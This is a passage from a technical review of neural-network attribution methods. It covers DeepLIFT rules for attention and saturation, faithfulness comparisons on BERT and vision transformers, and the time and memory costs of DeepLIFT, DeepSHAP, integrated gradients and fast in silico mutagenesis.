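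Some mismatch between scores and intervention effects is unavoidable, because resetting one factor of a product removes the full interaction, while the factor's score contains only half of it. In the two-ReLU product at (3, 2), resetting either factor to its reference value of 0 removes the whole output of 4, although each factor scores 2. As expected, the scores and effects agreed closely when the reference was very near the input, where interactions are negligible. The effect of resetting the whole scan branch also differed from the summed effects of resetting its parts by 0.54 to 0.93 logit units.

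The interventions also have a weakness, since they combine the selection parameters of one image with the features of another, a combination that may never have occurred in training. But this doesn't make the engineer's reading correct. A mechanism score is a share of the total under particular rules for dividing interactions, and finding out what a mechanism does for the prediction requires changing it and running the network.

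The tests cover only two VMamba networks, both with a single number per state channel and no output gate. Kakati and Puhan leave larger states, gated versions and other state-space models to future work.

### Attention in transformers

Transformers contain the same obstacles. An attention layer compares tokens (words or image patches) by multiplying a matrix of queries $Q$ by a matrix of keys $K$, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average a matrix of values $V$:

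$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query. There are two products and a softmax, and LayerNorm usually comes before or after.

One could build a complete set of DeepLIFT rules from the pieces above. The two-factor rule covers $QK^\top$ and $AV$, and MambaLIFT's LayerNorm rule applies unchanged. A softmax weight is $e^{z_i} \cdot \tfrac1s$, where $s$ is the sum of the exponentials. Rescale can cover the exponential and the reciprocal, the Linear rule the sum, and the two-factor rule the product. The scores would still depend on how a program arranges these steps.

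Such rules could matter when attention saturates. Suppose attention is split between two tokens whose logits are both 0 on the reference. If one logit rises to 10, that token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.99995. Only that logit has changed, so a complete rule must attribute the whole rise of 0.49995 to it, while gradient×input attributes about 0.0005.

Researchers have mostly developed layer-wise relevance propagation instead. *XAI for Transformers* treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows back only through the values. AttnLRP, a 2024 method by Achtibat and colleagues, also sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), AttnLRP's softmax rule follows from gradient×input, so it should give saturated weights the same near-zero scores. *Playing the network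 backward* (2026) still divides the transformer rules into these two groups, and neither group compares the input with a reference.

Sending credit through the attention weights may not help. You et al. compared both approaches on BERT, a language model, by correlating each word's score with the drop in the logit when they masked that word. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25, and integrated gradients was close to zero on both data sets. But AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews in a test that removed many words in order of score, so the ranking depends on the test. Masking one word at a time can also miss redundant words, as occlusion does in the saturation network.

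For vision transformers, Mehri and colleagues correct the gradient by holding the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator constant and halving the gradients at products of two branches. On a deletion test with ImageNet images, where a random order scores 26.5, this correction raised the score of gradient×input from 34.4 to 38.6. The score of FullGrad+, which sums gradient×input attributions over all layers, rose from 44.2 to 63.1. The comparison didn't include DeepLIFT.

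There is little direct evidence on DeepLIFT. In *Whatcha lookin' at?*, a university seminar report, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) applied it to a BERT model that answers questions about a paragraph. They rewrote the backward pass because PyTorch's tools couldn't handle BERT's modules, and changed the propagation algorithm to save memory, but they don't give their rules for products or the softmax. For the question of when Beyoncé became popular, the scores in the early layers highlight separators and punctuation, and the final scores highlight the answer, "late 1990s". They inspected heatmaps and clustered the results, but did not test whether removing words changed the answer.

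Afifi's deletion test on delivery-route networks covered attention layers, but it used Captum's version of DeepLIFT, which doesn't guarantee completeness for those layers. No one appears to have published a faithfulness test of DeepLIFT on a transformer with complete rules for the products, the softmax and LayerNorm together.

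## Time and memory

An attribution method's running time depends mainly on how many times it runs the network forwards and backwards. With one reference, Rescale takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If the reference is fixed, such as a black image, the software can store its activations and skip one forward pass for every later input. Shuffled DNA references are new for each sequence, so their activations can't be reused.

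Integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass per step, and DeepSHAP repeats Rescale for each of its references. In silico mutagenesis needs no backward pass, but it takes one forward pass for the unaltered sequence and three more for each DNA letter. The passes for altered sequences add up to 435 for MPRA-DragoNN's 145-letter fragments and 6,342 for ChromBPNet's 2,114-letter inputs.

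A backward pass takes somewhat longer than a forward pass. On the image classifier VMamba-T, Kakati and Puhan measured 0.012 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 seconds for gradient×input, which adds one backward pass. The backward pass therefore took about 1.25 times as long as the forward pass. The last column below uses this ratio, which will differ between networks.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total cost, in forward passes |
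|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Rescale, one reference | 2 | 1 | 3.25 |
| DeepSHAP, 20 references | 21 | 20 | 46 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 30 | 30 | 67.5 |
| Mutagenesis, 145 letters | 436 | 0 | 436 |
| Mutagenesis, 2,114 letters | 6,343 | 0 | 6,343 |

The DeepSHAP figure applies to software that runs the input only once. A package that reruns the input alongside every reference needs 40 forward passes.

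By this count, mutagenesis takes about 130 times as much computation as Rescale with one reference on the short fragment, and almost 2,000 times as much on the long sequence. Movva and colleagues call DeepLIFT "orders of magnitude faster" than mutagenesis. They give no timings, but the count supports the claim for a single reference. The advantage shrinks quickly as references are added. On the short fragment, mutagenesis takes only 9 or 10 times as much computation as DeepSHAP with 20 references, and the two take the same amount at about 190 references.

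The difference matters most when someone scores a whole data set. To find motifs in ChromBPNet's scores, Pampari and colleagues ran TF-MoDISco on 30,000 sequences. Scoring that many by mutagenesis would take 190 million forward passes, while Rescale with one reference would take 60,000 forward and 30,000 backward passes. But for a single genetic variant, mutagenesis takes less computation, because it needs only one forward pass for each version of the sequence.

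### Measured times on VMamba

Kakati and Puhan timed several methods on a GeForce RTX 5060, a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the median time per image and the peak memory.

| Method | VMamba-T, seconds | VMamba-T, GB | VMamba-B, seconds | VMamba-B, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| Gradient×input | 0.027 | 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.35 |
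| MambaLRP | 0.056 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 0.191 | 1.18 | 0.510 | 3.20 |
| MambaLIFT, one reference | 2.17 | 0.54 | 3.23 | 1.20 |
| MambaLIFT, four references in turn | 8.66 | 0.54 | 12.9 | 1.20 |
| MambaLIFT, four references in one batch | 3.17 | 2.26 | 6.77 | 5.14 |

Integrated gradients makes 30 times as many passes as gradient×input but took only 7 times as long on VMamba-T and 13 times as long on VMamba-B. It also needed eight to nine times the memory, so it probably processed many steps in parallel. A batch of images uses a graphics card more fully than a single image, which leaves much of it idle. Pass counts therefore overestimate the running time of any method whose passes are independent of one another, such as DeepSHAP or mutagenesis.

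MambaLIFT, the extension of DeepLIFT to VMamba, took 2.17 seconds on VMamba-T with one reference. Its two forward passes and one backward pass should take about 0.04 seconds, less than a fiftieth of that. Kakati and Puhan mainly blame double-precision arithmetic and the separate backward pass for each reference. But one reference needs only one backward pass, so the separate passes can't explain this slowdown. Double precision can explain some of it, because consumer graphics cards are much slower with 64-bit numbers than with the 32-bit numbers that the released VMamba models use.

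The selective scan probably also accounts for much of the time and memory, although Kakati and Puhan don't list it as a cause. To check that the scores add up at every stage, they compute the scan one step at a time and store every hidden state. The first block works on a 56×56 grid, so each scan direction has 3,136 steps that must run in sequence.

The batch timings also support this. If double-precision arithmetic kept the card fully busy, four references in one batch would take about four times as long as one. They took only 1.5 times as long on VMamba-T and 2.1 times as long on VMamba-B. Much of the time with one reference therefore seems to be overhead that the references in a batch can share, as expected from thousands of small steps in sequence. Kakati and Puhan also name a more efficient backward scan as future work.

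These times are weak evidence of how long the Rescale rule itself takes. At each nonlinearity, Rescale needs two subtractions and a division per unit, which is very little computation compared with a convolution. MambaLIFT also applies rules for products, normalisation and memory, and Kakati and Puhan note that they didn't compare the methods at matched precision. On an ordinary convolutional network, a single-precision implementation that replaces only the derivative at each nonlinearity, as Captum does, should run in much closer to the time expected from the number of passes.

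### The same rule in different packages

Koenen and Wright timed DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on dense networks and convolutional image networks. They compared their R package, innsight, with Captum, SHAP, deeplift and two packages for other methods, running each job on a single processor thread. The networks were untrained, which shouldn't affect the running time. By default, the networks had two layers and one output, and the image networks had five filters and took batches of sixteen 64×64 images. Koenen and Wright varied one setting at a time, up to 20 layers, 500 filters or 320×320 images, and averaged the times over 20 repetitions.

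On images, Rescale ran almost 10 times slower in innsight than in Captum as the number of outputs grew. With 20 references, DeepSHAP was also considerably slower in innsight than in Captum or SHAP, because it repeats the same calculation. The choice of package can therefore change the running time about as much as going from one reference to ten.

The ranking also depends on the network. For deep dense networks, innsight was 10 to 15 times slower than Captum, but faster than the original deeplift package by a similar factor or more. For image networks with more layers, Rescale was slower in innsight than in deeplift. These comparisons leave out the time innsight and deeplift take to convert a network before computing attributions. Captum and SHAP don't need this conversion.

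All the packages finished within a few seconds, even for deep networks and several large images, so the choice of package hardly matters for explaining a handful of predictions. It matters more for large data sets, where innsight has the further disadvantage of running only on CPUs.

### Memory

A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so the software has to store them until the backward pass reaches the input. A forward pass alone can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. On VMamba-T, a forward pass needed 0.02 GB and gradient×input needed 0.15 GB. Mutagenesis uses only forward passes, so it can run on a card too small for any of the backward methods if it processes only a few sequences at a time.

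Rescale needs the activations from both the input and the reference, so it should use about twice as much memory as gradient×input. Double precision would double the memory again. The two doublings would raise the 0.15 GB for gradient×input to 0.60 GB, close to the 0.54 GB that MambaLIFT used with one reference.

Processing several references in one batch saves time but multiplies memory use. On VMamba-B, a batch of four references needed 5.14 GB of the card's 8 GB, so at the same rate seven would not fit. Processing the four one at a time used only 1.20 GB but took almost twice as long.

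Zhu and colleagues chose DeepLIFT for DeepGP, their disease-risk network, partly because it needed substantially less memory than SHAP at the scale of their data. In the main text, they give no figures for this comparison and don't specify which SHAP algorithm they used. If that algorithm holds many references in memory at once, the difference would be unsurprising, because their DeepLIFT calculation used only one, the average value of each SNP.

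DeepGP's reported figures for prediction, which don't include attribution, are 57.4 milliseconds and 0.17 GiB of memory per person on an NVIDIA A10 graphics card. DeepGP needs an attribution method whose running time doesn't grow with the number of features, because replacing about 100,000 SNPs one at a time, at 57.4 milliseconds each, would take 96 minutes per person. Batching would shorten this, but probably not enough to make it practical for thousands of people.

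### Faster mutagenesis

Most of the computation in mutagenesis is redundant, because changing one letter leaves most of a convolutional network's activations unchanged. In a network like MPRA-DragoNN, which has three convolutional layers with filters of length 5, one mutation can affect 5 positions in the first layer, 9 in the second and 13 in the third. Each layer has more than 130 positions, so over 90 per cent of its outputs stay the same.

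*fastISM* (Nair, Shrikumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this redundancy to make mutagenesis more than 10 times faster for commonly used convolutional networks. Two of DeepLIFT's creators, Shrikumar and Kundaje, worked on it. According to the fastISM documentation, the method works because most of the computing time goes to convolutional layers, where a mutation affects only a limited range of positions. The speedup should be smaller when a network's filters cover long stretches of DNA, because each mutation then affects more positions. An attention layer would remove most of the speedup, since every position can depend on every other.

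*Accelerating in-silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing* (Schreiber, Nair and colleagues, 2021) goes further with Yuzu, a method that needs a constant number of forward passes regardless of sequence length. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much smaller number of weighted sums. The changes a mutation causes in a convolutional layer form such a list. A convolution is also linear, so it can process the changes from several mutations as one sum. If the mutations are far enough apart, their effects don't overlap, and one can read each effect directly from the result.

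The published version of the Yuzu paper (2022) notes that fastISM reduces the work in each forward pass but not the number of passes, so it needs large batches to gain speed. Yuzu's documentation, copied at Ecosyste.ms, claims calculations "an order of magnitude faster" than ordinary mutagenesis.

A tenfold speed-up would cut the time for mutagenesis to that of about 44 forward passes for 145 letters and 634 for 2,114 letters. On the short sequence, mutagenesis would then take about 13 times as long as Rescale with one reference, and about as long as DeepSHAP with 20. On the long sequence, it would still take about 14 times as long as DeepSHAP with 20 references. These estimates are rough because the speed-ups and the time for a backward pass come from different networks, but speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer DeepSHAP for short sequences.

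Another approach is to estimate the mutation effects from gradients. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, use a first-order Taylor expansion. Replacing letter $r$ with letter $b$ lowers one input channel from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in the output is

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_r}.$$

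One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all mutations of a sequence. The formula is the same as for DeepLIFT's hypothetical scores, with gradients in place of multipliers. Like other gradient scores, these estimates can miss changes in the output when a unit is saturated.

Averaging gradients over part of a path can detect some of these changes. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* does this for RNA transcripts, integrating the gradient from the actual sequence towards a single repeated letter, such as all Gs. The best distance to go along the path isn't obvious, so the study tuned it on 412 transcripts, using the correlation with real mutagenesis scores as the measure of success. It found that the quality of the approximation depends on how complex the network is.

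The number of outputs can also change which method takes less computation. Mutagenesis gives the effects on all of a network's outputs from the same forward passes, while a backward method needs a separate backward pass for each output. A tutorial for fastISM uses DeepSEA Beluga, which predicts 2,002 chromatin features from 2,000 letters of DNA. Ordinary mutagenesis takes 6,001 forward passes for all the features. Rescale with one reference takes 2 forward and 2,002 backward passes, equivalent to about 2,500 forward passes at the ratio measured on VMamba-T. With three references, Rescale would take more computation than mutagenesis, even without fastISM or Yuzu to speed up mutagenesis.
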